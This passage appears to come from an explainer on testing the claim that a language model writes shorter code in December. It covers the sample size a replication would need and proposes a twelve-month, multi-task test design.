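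A failed replication isn't decisive either if it is too small. Judging by the spread in Lynch's data, a repeat would need about 140 answers for each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the same size. Someone who collected only 20 answers for each month and found no gap would have learned very little about whether one exists.

A better test would use all twelve months, several days in each month and at least ten different tasks, and would check both how long the code is and whether it works. December should give the shortest answers on about one task in twelve if dates affect length arbitrarily, and on most tasks if the winter-break theory is right.
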